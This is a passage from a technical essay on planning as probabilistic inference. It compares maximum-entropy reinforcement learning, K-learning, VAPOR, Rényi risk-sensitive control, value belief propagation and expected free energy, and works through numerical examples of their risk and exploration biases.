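The planner no longer favours spread in outcomes, but the penalty on its policy still affects which states it prefers. Suppose it can enter one of two rooms, each with ten actions and a uniform prior. In the first room, one action is worth 2 and the other nine are worth −10. In the second, all ten are worth 1. At α = 1 the planner would almost always choose the good action in the first room and average 1.999. But the penalty for picking one action out of ten is about log 10, or 2.30, so the first room's value is −0.30,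 while the second's is 1. The planner therefore enters the second room 79 per cent of the time.

This preference for states with many acceptable actions fades as α rises. The first room's value is close to 2 − 2.30/α, so it becomes the better room once α passes 2.30. As α goes to infinity, V(s) approaches the highest Q(s,a) and the recursion becomes the ordinary Bellman equation. With fixed dynamics, raising α only makes the planner more deterministic, whereas in the original query it also strengthened the bias toward high-variance actions. A user can therefore safely raise α to weaken the entropy term.

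Leaving out the uniform prior, as Levine does, matters when some states offer more actions than others. A state with ten actions worth 0 each then has a value of 2.30, while a state with one action worth 1 has a value of 1, so the planner would choose the state with ten worthless actions. Dividing by the number of actions removes this effect.

The entropy term is also why the match with Taylor's formula is exact only for one decision. In the earlier example of an agent deferring to a successor, the recursion gives deferring a value of 1.43 instead of 1.76 because it subtracts a penalty of 0.33 for the successor's departure from a uniform choice. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) drops the action entropy from the objective, which then becomes ordinary expected reward as the paper's separate risk parameter approaches zero.

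### Maximum causal entropy and its algorithms

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) traces this kind of control to the maximum causal entropy framework that Brian Ziebart set out in 2010. The entropy is "causal" because the framework adds up the entropy of each action given only the states and actions so far. It does not reward randomness in the environment or let an action depend on chance outcomes that have yet to occur.

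The recursion is also easy to learn from experience, without a model of the dynamics. Soft Q-learning keeps an estimate of Q(s,a) and, after each real step, moves it towards r + V(s′). The environment draws s′ with its true probabilities, so the estimate settles near r + E[V(s′)], the average that the correction requires. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more probable when high returns follow them. Levine shows that the maximum-entropy version only requires subtracting the logarithm of each action's probability from its reward. Soft actor-critic trains a policy and a value estimate together.

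Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) criticize the theory behind these algorithms in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, but acknowledge that they have performed well in practice wherever efficient exploration is not the bottleneck. Work from 2026 still builds on Ziebart and Levine.

### An unknown environment

So far the planner has known the dynamics. If an outcome depends on an unknown fact θ, the programmer can also hold the distribution of θ fixed and exclude θ from the policy's inputs. Levine's framework allows for policies that observe only part of the state. In the earlier slot-machine example, these two changes reduce the probability of playing from 85.3 to 37.8 per cent, which matches Taylor's formula.

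An agent that acts many times, however, can learn θ, and the information may be worth a short-term loss. Brendan O'Donoghue, Ian Osband and Catalin Ionescu base the strongest objection to the method on this point in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*. They argue that the framework leaves out the agent's uncertainty about its environment, so its so-called posterior probability that an action is optimal is not closely related to the probability that the action is best, given what the agent has seen.

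Their example has N actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent initially assigns each case a probability of one half. The remaining N − 2 actions give 0.999. Trying the second action once reveals which case is true. If the reward is 2, the agent should keep taking that action. If it is −2, the agent should switch to the first action, having received 3 less than the first action would have given. At even odds, trying the second action is worthwhile whenever the agent has more than three turns.

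They compare methods by regret:

| Method | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 1.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 2 |
| K-learning | at most 2.2 |
| Soft Q-learning | grows with N, at least in proportion to it |

Thompson sampling draws one possible environment at random from the agent's beliefs and acts as though it were true. It tries the unknown action half the time until it learns the action's payoff. Soft Q-learning uses the action's average payoff, which is 0, so it ranks the action below all the others. Raising α makes soft Q-learning more decisive but slower to learn. With 100 actions, it tries the unknown action about once in 270 turns at α = 1 and about once in 14,600 at α = 5.

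The problem is worse when the agent needs several steps to reach the information. In the DeepSea test, an agent starts at the top left of a square grid and moves down one row and either left or right at each step. Moving right carries a small penalty, and the only reward is in the bottom-right corner. In a 20-row grid, an agent that moves at random will go right every time in about one run in a million. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu found that Thompson sampling and K-learning could handle larger grids but soft Q-learning could not, and that small neural-network versions of the three methods showed much the same pattern.

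The objection applies to learning agents, but the correction still holds for a planner with a known model. In principle, a learning agent could also use fixed dynamics if it treated its own beliefs as part of the state. It would then value trying the unknown action for the better-informed choices that follow, without any optimism. But the number of possible sequences of actions and observations grows exponentially with the number of steps, so this is impractical in all but very simple problems.

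### Optimism that experience can correct

As a cheaper substitute, O'Donoghue's K-learning applies an exponential to the agent's uncertainty about its environment. For the unknown action above, this replaces the average of 0 with a certainty equivalent of

(1/α) · log( (exp(2α) + exp(−2α))/2 ),

which is 1.33 at α = 1 and approaches 2 as α rises. With 100 actions, an agent that weights them by these values picks the unknown one 43 per cent of the time at α = 5 and 99 per cent at α = 10.

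After one try, the agent knows whether the action pays 2 or −2 and is no longer optimistic about it. Suppose instead that the action tosses a fair coin every turn to decide between 2 and −2. An agent that applied the exponential to the coin would value the action the same after a thousand tosses as before the first. At α = 10, it would keep choosing the action 99 per cent of the time indefinitely, losing 1 per turn on average compared with the safe action.

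In plans of many steps, K-learning uses the soft Bellman recursion with an added bonus,

K(s,a) = E[r(s,a)] + ασ²/(2(n + 1)) + E[V(s′)],

where n counts how often the agent has taken action a in state s and σ reflects its initial uncertainty. With σ = 1 and α = 10, the bonus is 5 for an untried action, 0.5 after nine tries and 0.05 after 99. The average over next states stays plain, so chance events in the estimated dynamics bring no optimism. Uncertainty about the dynamics themselves goes into a larger σ.

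α grows on a schedule, roughly as the square root of the number of runs so far. The bonus for an action the agent neglects therefore grows slowly until the agent tries it again. O'Donoghue proves that total regret grows no faster than about the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the agent can list all the states and starts with suitable beliefs about them.

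*Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (O'Donoghue, 2023) adapts the idea to neural networks. One part of the algorithm improves the policy under the optimistic rewards, while another adjusts α to keep the optimism as small as the theory allows. O'Donoghue notes that an entropy term alone leads only to "local dithering", random variation around the current policy that doesn't push the agent towards distant states it knows little about. He also acknowledges that some of the most impressive results in the field came from agents that explored this way.

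Tarbouriech and colleagues define an action's optimality using the probability, given the agent's beliefs, that the best policy would reach a state and take that action there, instead of using a reward-weighted success variable. Their example is a chain of L states with an unknown reward of 1 or −1 at the far end. The agent receives a tiny penalty for each step and can leave at any point. Soft Q-learning assigns almost the same average value to going on and leaving, so it picks each about half the time. With 20 states, it needs around half a million runs to reach the end.

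Continuing along the chain is worthwhile only if the final reward is 1, so continuing for a few steps and then leaving can't be the best plan, whatever that reward is. The probability that Tarbouriech and colleagues define rules out leaving partway, because once the agent has taken a step along the chain, the only policy consistent with that step continues to the end. An agent that acts on this probability enters the chain half the time and needs two runs on average, as does Thompson sampling.

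Computing this probability is impractical in most problems, so they approximate it with a method called VAPOR. It chooses how often to visit each state and take each action, a frequency λ, by maximising

Σ λ · ( E[r] + σ · √(−2 log λ) ),

subject to the expected dynamics. The bonus is largest for actions that are uncertain and rarely chosen. If the policy takes an action in 1 per cent of runs, the bonus is 3.03σ, and at 50 per cent it is 1.18σ. When σ is zero it vanishes, however random the outcomes are. K-learning has a single α for the whole problem, whereas VAPOR in effect sets one for each state and action. It reaches the end of the chain on the first run.

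On 57 Atari games, a simplified version of VAPOR matched the peak score of a standard learning agent with about half as much play. It needed about two thirds as much play as the same agent with a fixed entropy bonus. The gain is useful but much smaller than the exponential one in the chain, which Tarbouriech and colleagues designed to penalize poor exploration.

### A separate setting for risk

Some designers want a planner that is averse to risk, for example because they do not fully trust its model. In *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence*, Kaito Ito and Kenji Kashima keep the dynamics fixed and change the measure of distance. Rényi divergences are a family that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the case of order 1. Using order 1 + η changes the first line of the recursion, in the notation used here with α = 1, to

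Q(s,a) = r(s,a) − (1/η) · log E[exp(−ηV(s′))].

As η approaches zero, the formula becomes the plain average. At η = −1 it is the optimistic backup, so the original query is at one end of the range. Positive values make the planner risk-averse. The table uses the formula to compare the safe payment with the original gamble and with its mirror image, which has the same expected utility but a rare large loss.

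| η | Probability of the gamble | Probability of the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (the original query) | 0.853 | 0.474 |
| −0.5 | 0.623 | 0.452 |
| 0 (plain average) | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.290 | 0.060 |

Only η = 0 treats the two alike, as Taylor's standard requires. The figure of 0.623 at η = −0.5 came from averaging two sampled utilities inside the exponential. Averaging n samples always corresponds to η = −1/n, so a programmer who uses too few samples unintentionally chooses a risk-seeking η.

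Ito and Kashima also prove that η makes no difference when the dynamics are deterministic, even though the policy is random. Under the best policy, Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) is the same for every action, so the planner's random choices add no spread to the quantity being exponentiated. *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) extends the connection to continuous-time systems, for both risk-averse and risk-seeking control. An earlier approach based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence covered only the risk-averse case.

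### Planning with many simulated runs

When there are too many states to list, a planner can use sequential Monte Carlo. It simulates many runs, called particles, in parallel, and at intervals copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control as Sequential Monte Carlo Inference* (2026) uses this method with a dynamics model and a cost that the user programs directly. It contrasts this with an earlier planner that took its weights from a maximum-entropy value estimate and needed many particles as well as a learned model and value function.

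Wishful thinking returns if a program weights particles by exp(αr) after sampling their random outcomes, then resamples them by weight. With 1,000 particles in the two-step example, about 500 take the safe chain and have a combined weight of 3,695. Of the 500 that take the risky chain, about five succeed, with a combined weight of about 110,000. After resampling, nearly all the particles are copies of those five. To keep the dynamics fixed, the program must average over next states before it weights an action, which requires either several simulated outcomes per action or a good estimate of V.

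*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo to infer a distribution over whole policies in problems with random transitions, without optimality variables or an added entropy term. An agent has full control over its policy, so inferring one need not involve assuming lucky transitions. However, weighting each policy by the exponential of the return from one simulated run would again favour policies with high-variance returns.

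## Inferring a policy that reacts to events

Levine's correction returns a policy, so each action can depend on the state the planner has reached. Many other methods of planning by inference, including Attias's, return a sequence of actions fixed in advance. A fixed sequence is enough if the dynamics are deterministic, because the planner can work out where each action will lead, but if the dynamics are random, the planner can't adjust later actions to what has happened.

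### A coin seen before the call

Suppose a planner sees how a coin has landed and then calls heads or tails, with a reward of 1 for a correct call. A fixed sequence of actions must set the call in advance, so it wins half the time. A reactive plan calls whatever the coin shows and wins every time. If the reward requires ten correct calls in a row, a fixed sequence wins on average once in 1,024 attempts, while the reactive plan still always wins.

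Replanning after each event doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the planner must first choose between playing the one-coin game and taking a guaranteed 0.6. If it scores the game by the best fixed sequence of actions, it values the game at 0.5 and takes the 0.6. If it had played, it would have seen the coin, replanned and won 1. Ignoring its future ability to react makes the planner too pessimistic, which is the opposite of the error caused by wishful thinking.

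A planner can also go wrong by reacting to events it has not yet seen. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues discuss determinization in hindsight, which draws all the random events in advance, finds the best plan for each draw and averages the results. This lets algorithms built for deterministic problems handle chance, but the method values each action as if the planner could see the future. The table gives each approach's value for the one-coin game, depending on when the planner sees the coin.

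| Approach | Coin seen before the call | Coin seen after the call |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reactive plan | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hindsight | 1 | 1 |

Only the reactive plan gets both values right, but there are many more reactive plans than action sequences. With two actions and two possible events at each of four steps, there are 16 sequences but 32,768 reactive plans, whose actions may depend on everything seen so far. Planners therefore build a policy one state at a time instead of comparing whole plans.

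### Improving a policy by expectation-maximisation

Toussaint and Storkey build such a policy with expectation-maximisation, a method for fitting a model with hidden variables. In their model, described earlier, runs have random lengths and the probability of success is proportional to the expected discounted return. The method fits the policy's action probabilities as parameters and treats the states, actions and length of the run as hidden variables.

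Each round has two steps. In the expectation step, the planner keeps its current policy π, assumes success, and computes how probable each action was in each state. In the maximisation step, it adopts those probabilities as its new policy:

π_new(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · Q(s,a),

where Q(s,a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The calculation needs only one sweep forwards from the start and one backwards from the reward. The backward messages count the steps remaining until the reward, so the same messages serve runs of every length.

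In the coin game, a policy that initially calls at random becomes perfect after one round. When the coin shows heads, only calling heads can lead to success, so the new policy always calls heads. The same holds for tails.

The method is risk-neutral because the success probability is proportional to reward itself. In the example with the safe payment, each round halves the odds of choosing the gamble, just as each extra utility factor did for a single decision.

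The expectation step still produces wishful forecasts, because it assumes success and therefore that every gamble wins. But the maximisation step keeps only the action probabilities, and the next round starts again from the true dynamics. If the success probability were exp(αU), suitably scaled, the rounds would instead lead to the policy with the highest certainty equivalent, as repeated conditioning did.

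Toussaint and Storkey also give a greedier update, which picks the action with the highest Q(s,a) in each state. They used it in their experiments because it converges faster. It can also restore an action whose probability has reached zero, which the gradual update cannot do. With exact messages, the greedy version is in effect policy iteration, a classical algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The method differs from policy iteration when the messages are approximate, as in their continuous control example, which represents beliefs about the state with normal distributions. A longer report, *Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDPs* (Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey, 2006), extends the approach to problems where the planner observes only part of the state.

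### One energy term and several kinds of inference

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues classify expectation-maximisation as planning by learning because it changes the model's parameters, whereas inference normally keeps the model fixed. They asked which kind of inference on a fixed model amounts to planning, and found that researchers had used the same name for several kinds.

Marginal inference adds up the weights of all runs. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference finds the single run with the largest weight. Marginal MAP finds the action sequence with the largest total weight, summed over all possible random outcomes. The proposed alternative, planning inference, finds the best policy.

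All of these can take the form of a search for a distribution q over runs that maximises

(1/α) · ( E_q[ log p(s₁) + Σ ( log p(s′|s,a) + αr ) ] + H ).

The negative of the average in this expression is called the energy, and it is the same for every kind of inference. H is an entropy term, and it is the only part that differs. (The paper writes λ for α and calls it a risk parameter.)

The table lists the entropy terms, where R is the return and k is the number of actions. The sums are over the steps of the plan. The last column gives each method's result for the coin game at α = 1, after taking the logarithm and dividing by α. The correct value is 1.

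| Inference | Quantity it computes | Entropy term H | Coin game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, no action prior | Sum of p(states\|actions) · exp(αR) over all runs | H(s₁) + Σ H(s′,a\|s) | 1.31 |
| Planning | Highest average of exp(αR) for any policy | H(s₁) + Σ H(s′\|s,a) | 1 |
| Marginal MAP | Highest average of exp(αR) for any action sequence | H(s₁) + Σ ( H(s′,a\|s) − H(a) ) | 0.62 |
| MAP | Highest p(states\|actions) · exp(αR) for any single run | 0 | 0.31 |
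| Marginal, uniform action prior | Average of exp(αR) when actions are random | H(s₁) + Σ ( H(s′,a\|s) − log k ) | 0.62 |

The planning entropy comes from adding a policy to marginal inference. At each step, the entropy of a run splits into H(a|s), for the action, and H(s′|s,a), for the next state. We multiply the weight of each run by the probability of its actions under a policy π, and choose π to maximize the total. For any q, the best π has the same action probabilities as q. This adds −H(a|s) to the objective, which cancels the action entropy and leaves H(s′|s,a).

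### Why the values fall in order

Because the energy is shared, comparing the entropy terms is enough to rank the methods. For every problem,

MAP ≤ marginal MAP ≤ planning ≤ marginal without a prior,

and marginal inference with a uniform prior also gives at most the marginal MAP value. The gap between planning and marginal without a prior is the entropy of the policy, which is never negative. Removing the action prior lets marginal inference count every action sequence in full, so it can report a value higher than any policy achieves.

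The entropy terms of planning and marginal MAP differ at each step by the mutual information between state and action, which measures how much the action reveals about the state. This is zero for a fixed sequence and log 2, or 0.69, for a policy that always matches the coin. Marginal MAP subtracts this amount, so its objective gives the perfect policy a score of 0.31, lower than the 0.62 it gives a fixed call.

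Even that 0.62 is too high for a fixed call, which wins only half the time. With the call fixed as heads, marginal MAP's distribution gives heads a probability of 73 per cent. In this example, the method underestimates the planner's ability to react and overestimates the chance of heads.

When the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is known, MAP, marginal MAP and planning all give the same value, which supports the earlier use of fixed sequences in such problems. With random dynamics, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues expect marginal MAP to do best among the older methods because it gives the tightest lower bound on the planning value. But exact marginal MAP is computationally hard even for a simple chain of states, where the other methods, including planning, are manageable.

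The order of the values does not determine which method chooses the best action. The values from the two marginal methods differ by a constant, so both methods favour the same actions, although one overestimates the value of planning and the other underestimates it. Also, for any positive α, the methods approximate the best exponential utility, not the best expected return.

### Value belief propagation

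If the planner can list all the states, planning inference needs one pass backwards through the steps and one forwards. The backward messages are

m(s) = maxₐ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) · m(s′),

starting from exp(αR) at the end when there is a single final reward. Compared with the optimistic backup, the average over actions has become a maximum, but the sum over next states still averages exponentials. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues say that this recovers "the standard Bellman backups". They are the standard updates for a planner whose utility is exp(αR), which at a positive α is a planner that likes risk.

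The main practical contribution is a version for states with many parts. Fifty on-off parts have about 10^15 joint states, too many to list. But if each part's next value depends on only two parts and the action, its table has eight entries per action, and all fifty tables together have 400 entries per action.

Loopy belief propagation is a common way to approximate marginal inference in such systems. Neighbouring variables exchange messages repeatedly until their local distributions stop changing. These distributions agree wherever they overlap, but they need not come from any single distribution over the whole system. The method estimates the total entropy by adding up local entropies and correcting for variables counted more than once. Value belief propagation does the same with the planning entropy, so its messages favour the best action instead of summing over all actions.

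At the exact planning entropy, the message formulas break down. The algorithm therefore combines the actions with

( Σₐ x(a)^(1/ε) )^ε,

where x(a) is the message for action a. Setting ε = 1 gives a sum, and the expression approaches the maximum as ε approaches zero. In their main experiments, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.01 as the algorithm ran. They prove that this smoothing is equivalent to rewarding the entropy of the policy with a weight of ε/α, which connects the method to maximum-entropy planning.

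The messages may not converge, and if they do, the result may not be the best solution. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues improve convergence by averaging old messages with new ones. They also offer a simpler objective that leaves out the correction for dependence between parts. This objective has no local peaks below its maximum, so a standard solver can find that maximum, but its value can be higher than any policy can achieve. As α approaches zero, maximising it becomes a linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints.

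### Results at different levels of randomness

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested these methods on 5,000 synthetic problems with random dynamics. Each part of the state had two possible values, the planner had two actions, and a run lasted four time steps. They controlled the randomness with a normalised entropy that runs from 0, where the next state is certain, to 1, where it is uniformly random. The problems were small enough to solve exactly, so the researchers could measure each method's error in estimating the best value and how much worse its first action was than the best first action.

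When randomness was high, value belief propagation did better than every other kind of inference, including exact marginal MAP. The simpler objectives also beat exact marginal MAP, but by a smaller margin. When randomness was low, exact MAP and exact marginal MAP did better than value belief propagation. A fixed sequence of actions is then nearly as good as a policy, so the exact methods lose little by ignoring reactions, while value belief propagation still has errors from its approximate messages.

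The comparison also covered two existing planners. ARollout scores each first action by approximate marginal inference, which in effect assumes that later actions are random. SOGBOFA, the runner-up in a 2018 planning competition, uses an approximate form of marginal MAP to search for the fixed sequence of actions that best supports each first action. An idealised version of SOGBOFA stayed close to exact marginal MAP throughout. When randomness was low, ARollout and exact marginal inference estimated values badly but still chose good actions, because their estimates were wrong by about the same amount for every action.

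These problems test whether a method can plan to react, but they cannot reveal a risk bias. Each has a single reward of 1, which the planner gets if one part of the state has the right value at the end. If a policy succeeds with probability P, its average exponential utility is

1 + P · (exp(α) − 1).

This rises with P for every positive α, so the policy with the highest exponential utility also has the highest expected reward. According to the paper's appendix, the single reward makes it possible to compare methods with any risk parameter. A test of risk bias needs at least three possible returns, such as the 0, 1 and 5 in the choice between the safe payment and the gamble.

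### The reactivity test

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues designed another problem in which the planner controls how much it will need to react. There are six locations, one of which is the goal, and a knob with settings from 0 to 5. The planner starts at the goal with the knob at 5 and is rewarded only for where it is at the end. It receives 1 if it is at the goal with the knob at 5, and 0.33 if it is there with a lower setting.

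With the knob at 5, the planner can move straight to the goal from any other location, but the correct move depends on its location. At lower settings, any move is more likely to lead to the goal, and at 0 every move does. Turning the knob, or trying to move while at the goal, sends the planner to a random location away from the goal.

Value belief propagation left the knob at 5 and stayed away from the goal until the last step, when it moved there and earned 1. The idealised SOGBOFA used its first five actions to turn the knob down to 0, and earned 0.33. A planner using exact MAP averages about 0.13.

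SOGBOFA's choice makes sense if the whole sequence of actions must be fixed in advance. The agent could end up in any of the five other locations, so a last move chosen in advance reaches the goal one time in five, for an average of 0.2, which is less than a certain 0.33. SOGBOFA replanned after every step, so it could have chosen the last move to suit its actual location, but its scores for earlier actions did not account for this. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues note that adding locations and steps can make the gap between the two planners arbitrarily large.

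The test isolates reactivity well, but the best policy is guaranteed a reward of 1. The exponential does not change the value of a guaranteed reward, so this problem does not test risk bias either.

### The competition domains

For a broader test, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues used six domains from the 2011 International Probabilistic Planning Competition, with ten problems in each. For each problem, they averaged the total reward over 30 runs of 40 steps. They tested each planner looking four and nine steps ahead, and reported the better score for each problem.

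Planning inference was competitive with the best existing methods in the four domains that were nearly deterministic, with a normalised entropy below 0.05. In Elevators, one of the four, ARollout did noticeably worse than the other methods, while value belief propagation matched or beat SOGBOFA on most problems. The two more random domains were Game of Life (average entropy 0.18), a noisy version of the grid simulation, and SysAdmin (0.23), which involves keeping a network of computers running. The new methods had a clear advantage over SOGBOFA in both.

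Value belief propagation matched the best method in each domain, while the older methods were less consistent. None of the domains was as random as the synthetic problems where value belief propagation had outperformed every other method. The experiments gave the planners generous computing time, up to 150,000 iterations per decision for value belief propagation, so the results are weak evidence about which method works best under a tight time limit.

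### What a positive risk parameter leaves in place

Rearranging the planning objective shows what happens to wishful thinking. It equals

E_q[R] − (1/α) · ( KL(q(s₁)‖p(s₁)) + Σ E_q[ KL(q(s′|s,a)‖p(s′|s,a)) ] ).

This objective leaves the policy free and penalises changes to the starting state and the dynamics, whereas Levine's corrected objective fixes the dynamics and penalises changes to the policy. As with the certainty equivalent, 1/α is the weight on the penalty for assuming better luck than the model predicts.

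As α approaches zero, the penalty for departing from the true dynamics grows without limit, so q has to keep them and the objective becomes the expected return. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove this and acknowledge that a positive α makes the planner risk-seeking. Like Levine, they use the exponential to get one factor per step.

Adding the coin game to the earlier choice separates the two faults. Suppose the planner can take a guaranteed 1, play the coin game for a prize of 1.5, or take the gamble that yields 5 one time in ten. In the coin game, the planner sees the coin before calling it.

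| Method | Guaranteed payment | Coin game | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed sequence by expected utility | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | Guaranteed payment |
| Planning inference, α = 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.76 | Gamble |
| Planning inference, α approaching 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Coin game |

The coin game has the highest expected utility. Planning inference values it correctly at every α, but picks it only when α is below about 0.5. Above that, it always takes the gamble, whereas the original query samples its actions and so would still sometimes choose another action.

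In the competition experiments, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues rescaled rewards to differ by at most 1 and set α to 0.3. Setting α to zero had led to poor solutions and messages that often failed to converge. They considered 0.3 close enough to the zero limit, but whether it is depends on how much the total return can vary. Over nine steps, totals could differ by about 9. At α = 0.3, a planner would prefer a gamble that returns either 9 or 0 to a guaranteed 3 whenever the chance of 9 exceeded 10.5 per cent, whereas a planner maximising expected utility would need a chance above 33 per cent.

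An appendix to the paper derives messages for the limit itself, keeping a small reward for policy entropy so that the messages remain well defined, and repeats the competition experiments. The results were similar, which suggests that risk bias had little effect in those domains. The experiments do not show what would happen in a problem built around a tempting gamble.

*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) describes the change of entropy term as turning inference into the maximisation of expected reward. This is true only if q must also keep the true dynamics or if α approaches zero.

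### Averaging over chance before weighting a policy

*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* gives each policy a weight of exp(J), where J is its expected return. The exact version of this method avoids both faults because a policy can react to events and the return is averaged over chance before the exponential is applied. In the three-way choice, the best policies for the three options would have weights of exp(1), exp(1.5) and exp(0.5), so the coin game would rank first.

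The paper's worked example shows only a small difference from the original query. It has two actions, each with some chance of a reward of 1. If the chances are 0.9 and 0.1, exponentiating the expected reward picks the better action 69.0 per cent of the time, compared with 68.5 per cent for exponentiating the sampled reward. With only two possible rewards, the exponential again cannot change which action ranks first.

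Another of its examples shows how inferring a policy differs from choosing a random action at each step. One action ends the run with a reward of 1. The other gives no reward and has an even chance of returning the planner to the same choice. A policy drawn from the inferred distribution makes the same choice on every visit, and the policy that takes the reward has a probability of 73 per cent. Maximum-entropy planning makes a new random choice on each visit and takes the reward only 55 per cent of the time. Part of this gap arises because maximum-entropy planning leaves out the uniform action prior, which lets the planner gain entropy by returning to the choice. Including the prior raises the figure to 65 per cent.

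An experiment in a slippery grid comes closer to testing reactivity and risk together. Each move goes in the intended direction only half the time. The shortest route to a goal worth 5 passes a swamp worth −5, and moving away from the swamp first avoids the risk of slipping into it. When sequential Monte Carlo simulated each policy with its own random slips, the planner often took the short route, but it mostly took the safer one when policies that took the same action in the same place shared the same slips.

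If each policy is tested with its own random draws, a risky policy can survive because its draws were luckier than the others'. Using the same draws for every policy in a batch makes the comparison fairer, but the algorithm can then favour whichever policy suits those particular draws, much as planning with hindsight does. Training therefore has to average over many batches, each with fresh draws. The experiments used 50,000 batches.

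## Expected free energy as a remedy

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that treats perception and action as parts of a single inference process. It represents an agent's goals as a preference distribution, p̂, which gives high probability to the outcomes the agent wants. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, describe such an agent as inferring which actions it most probably took, given that it achieved its goals. Inferring actions this way caused the wishful thinking in the three-line query. But active inference usually scores policies differently. The agent predicts each policy's outcomes without assuming success, then compares the prediction with its preferences. The resulting score is the expected free energy, G, and lower is better.

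### Risk, ambiguity and information gain

Let x be the outcome of an action and o what the agent observes of it. The expected free energy of action a is

G(a) = KL(p(o|a)‖p̂(o)) + E[H(o|x)].

The first term is called risk, although it has little to do with risk in the economist's sense. It measures how far the predicted observations depart from the preferred ones. The second term, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty about the observation once the outcome is known, which is high if the agent's sensors are noisy. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, define the two terms in this way. The same quantity can also be written as

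G(a) = −E[log p̂(o)] − E[KL(p(x|o,a)‖p(x|a))],

which is minus the expected log preference, minus the information gain. Information gain is the amount by which the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs about x.

The expected log preference term prevents wishful thinking. If preferences are proportional to exp(αU), then log p̂ = αU − log Z, where Z is the normalising constant. Its average for action a is αE[U|a] − log Z, and Z is the same for every action. The logarithm undoes the exponential before the averaging, so the spread of outcomes has no effect. An agent that weighted each action by p(a) times the exponential of this average would follow Taylor's formula exactly.

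Expected free energy includes one more term. When the agent can see the outcome directly, ambiguity is zero and the information gain equals the entropy of the predicted outcomes, so

−G(a) = αE[U|a] + H(x|a) − log Z.

The score therefore differs from expected utility by an entropy bonus.

### The safe payment and the gamble again

In the choice between a guaranteed 1 and a one-in-ten chance of 5, the possible utilities are 0, 1 and 5. At α = 1 the preference distribution gives them probabilities of 0.7, 1.8 and 97.6 per cent.

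| | Safe payment | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected log preference | −4.02 | −4.52 |
| Entropy of the outcome | 0 | 0.33 |
| Expected free energy | 4.02 | 4.20 |

The safe payment has the better score. If the agent samples actions with probability proportional to exp(−G), it gambles 45.6 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent under the query and 37.8 per cent under Taylor's formula.

The remaining bias depends on how many outcomes are possible and how evenly the probability is spread over them, but not on the stakes. The agent chooses an even chance of 0 or 20 over a certain 10 two times in three, because the gamble gets an entropy bonus of log 2. It chooses an even chance of 0 or 2 over a certain 1 just as often. But the query's bias grows steeply with the stakes.

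Raising α makes the bonus less important, just as it made the policy's entropy less important in maximum-entropy planning. In the main example, the gamble scores better only when α is below 0.65. The query has the opposite fault, since it favours the gamble at high α.

Risk is lowest when the predictions match the preferences, so an action that guarantees the best outcome doesn't always have the lowest risk. At α = 1, a guaranteed utility of 5 has a risk of 0.02. A lottery over utilities of 0, 1 and 5 with exactly the preferred probabilities has zero risk, so it scores better even though its average utility is only 4.90.

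The bonus also depends on how finely the programmer divides the outcomes. Suppose the gamble can be lost in 100 equally likely ways that differ only in an irrelevant detail. If each has utility 0 and a preference proportional to exp(0), the entropy of the gamble rises by 4.14 and the agent gambles 98 per cent of the time. Dividing the original preference for losing among the 100 variants removes the effect.

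### Which distribution does the averaging

Suppose a good state is worth 0.001 and a bad state is worth 0. Action A leads to the good state 99 per cent of the time and action B 50 per cent of the time. The expected log preference averages the logarithm of the preference over predicted outcomes. Averaging the logarithm of the prediction over preferred outcomes instead can reverse the choice between A and B.

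| Score | A | B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.00099 | 0.00050 | A |
| Log preference, averaged over predictions | −0.69266 | −0.69315 | A |
| Log prediction, averaged over preferences | −2.31 | −0.69 | B |
| Risk (lower is better) | 0.64 | almost 0 | B |

With α = 1, the preference distribution gives the good state a probability of 50.025 per cent, so averaging over preferences counts the bad state almost as much as the good one. This penalises A heavily for making the bad state improbable, and an action that always led to the good state would score minus infinity.

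Risk averages in the right direction but still ranks B first, because B's entropy is 0.64 higher and its expected utility is only 0.00049 lower. If the good state were worth more than 1.3, A would have the lower risk. Averaging in the right direction therefore recovers expected utility from the log preference, but not from the whole divergence.

### Where the score comes from

Writers on active inference often present expected free energy as variational free energy extended into the future. Variational inference fits beliefs to an observation by minimising variational free energy, which equals complexity minus accuracy. Complexity measures how far the observation moves beliefs from the prior, and accuracy measures how well the new beliefs explain the observation.

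Millidge and colleagues argue that extending variational free energy to future observations gives a different quantity from expected free energy. When we average over those observations, the complexity term becomes the expected information gain. Free energy increases with complexity, so an agent that minimises it should avoid learning. Expected free energy replaces the beliefs held after the observation with those held before it, which amounts to subtracting the information gain. Exploration therefore comes from that change rather than from minimising free energy in the future.

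The version called the free energy of the future has an unexpected advantage in dealing with wishful thinking. If preferences are over visible outcomes, it reduces to minus the expected log preference, so an agent that sampled actions by this score would follow Taylor's formula. The remaining bias in expected free energy comes from the term whose origin is in dispute.

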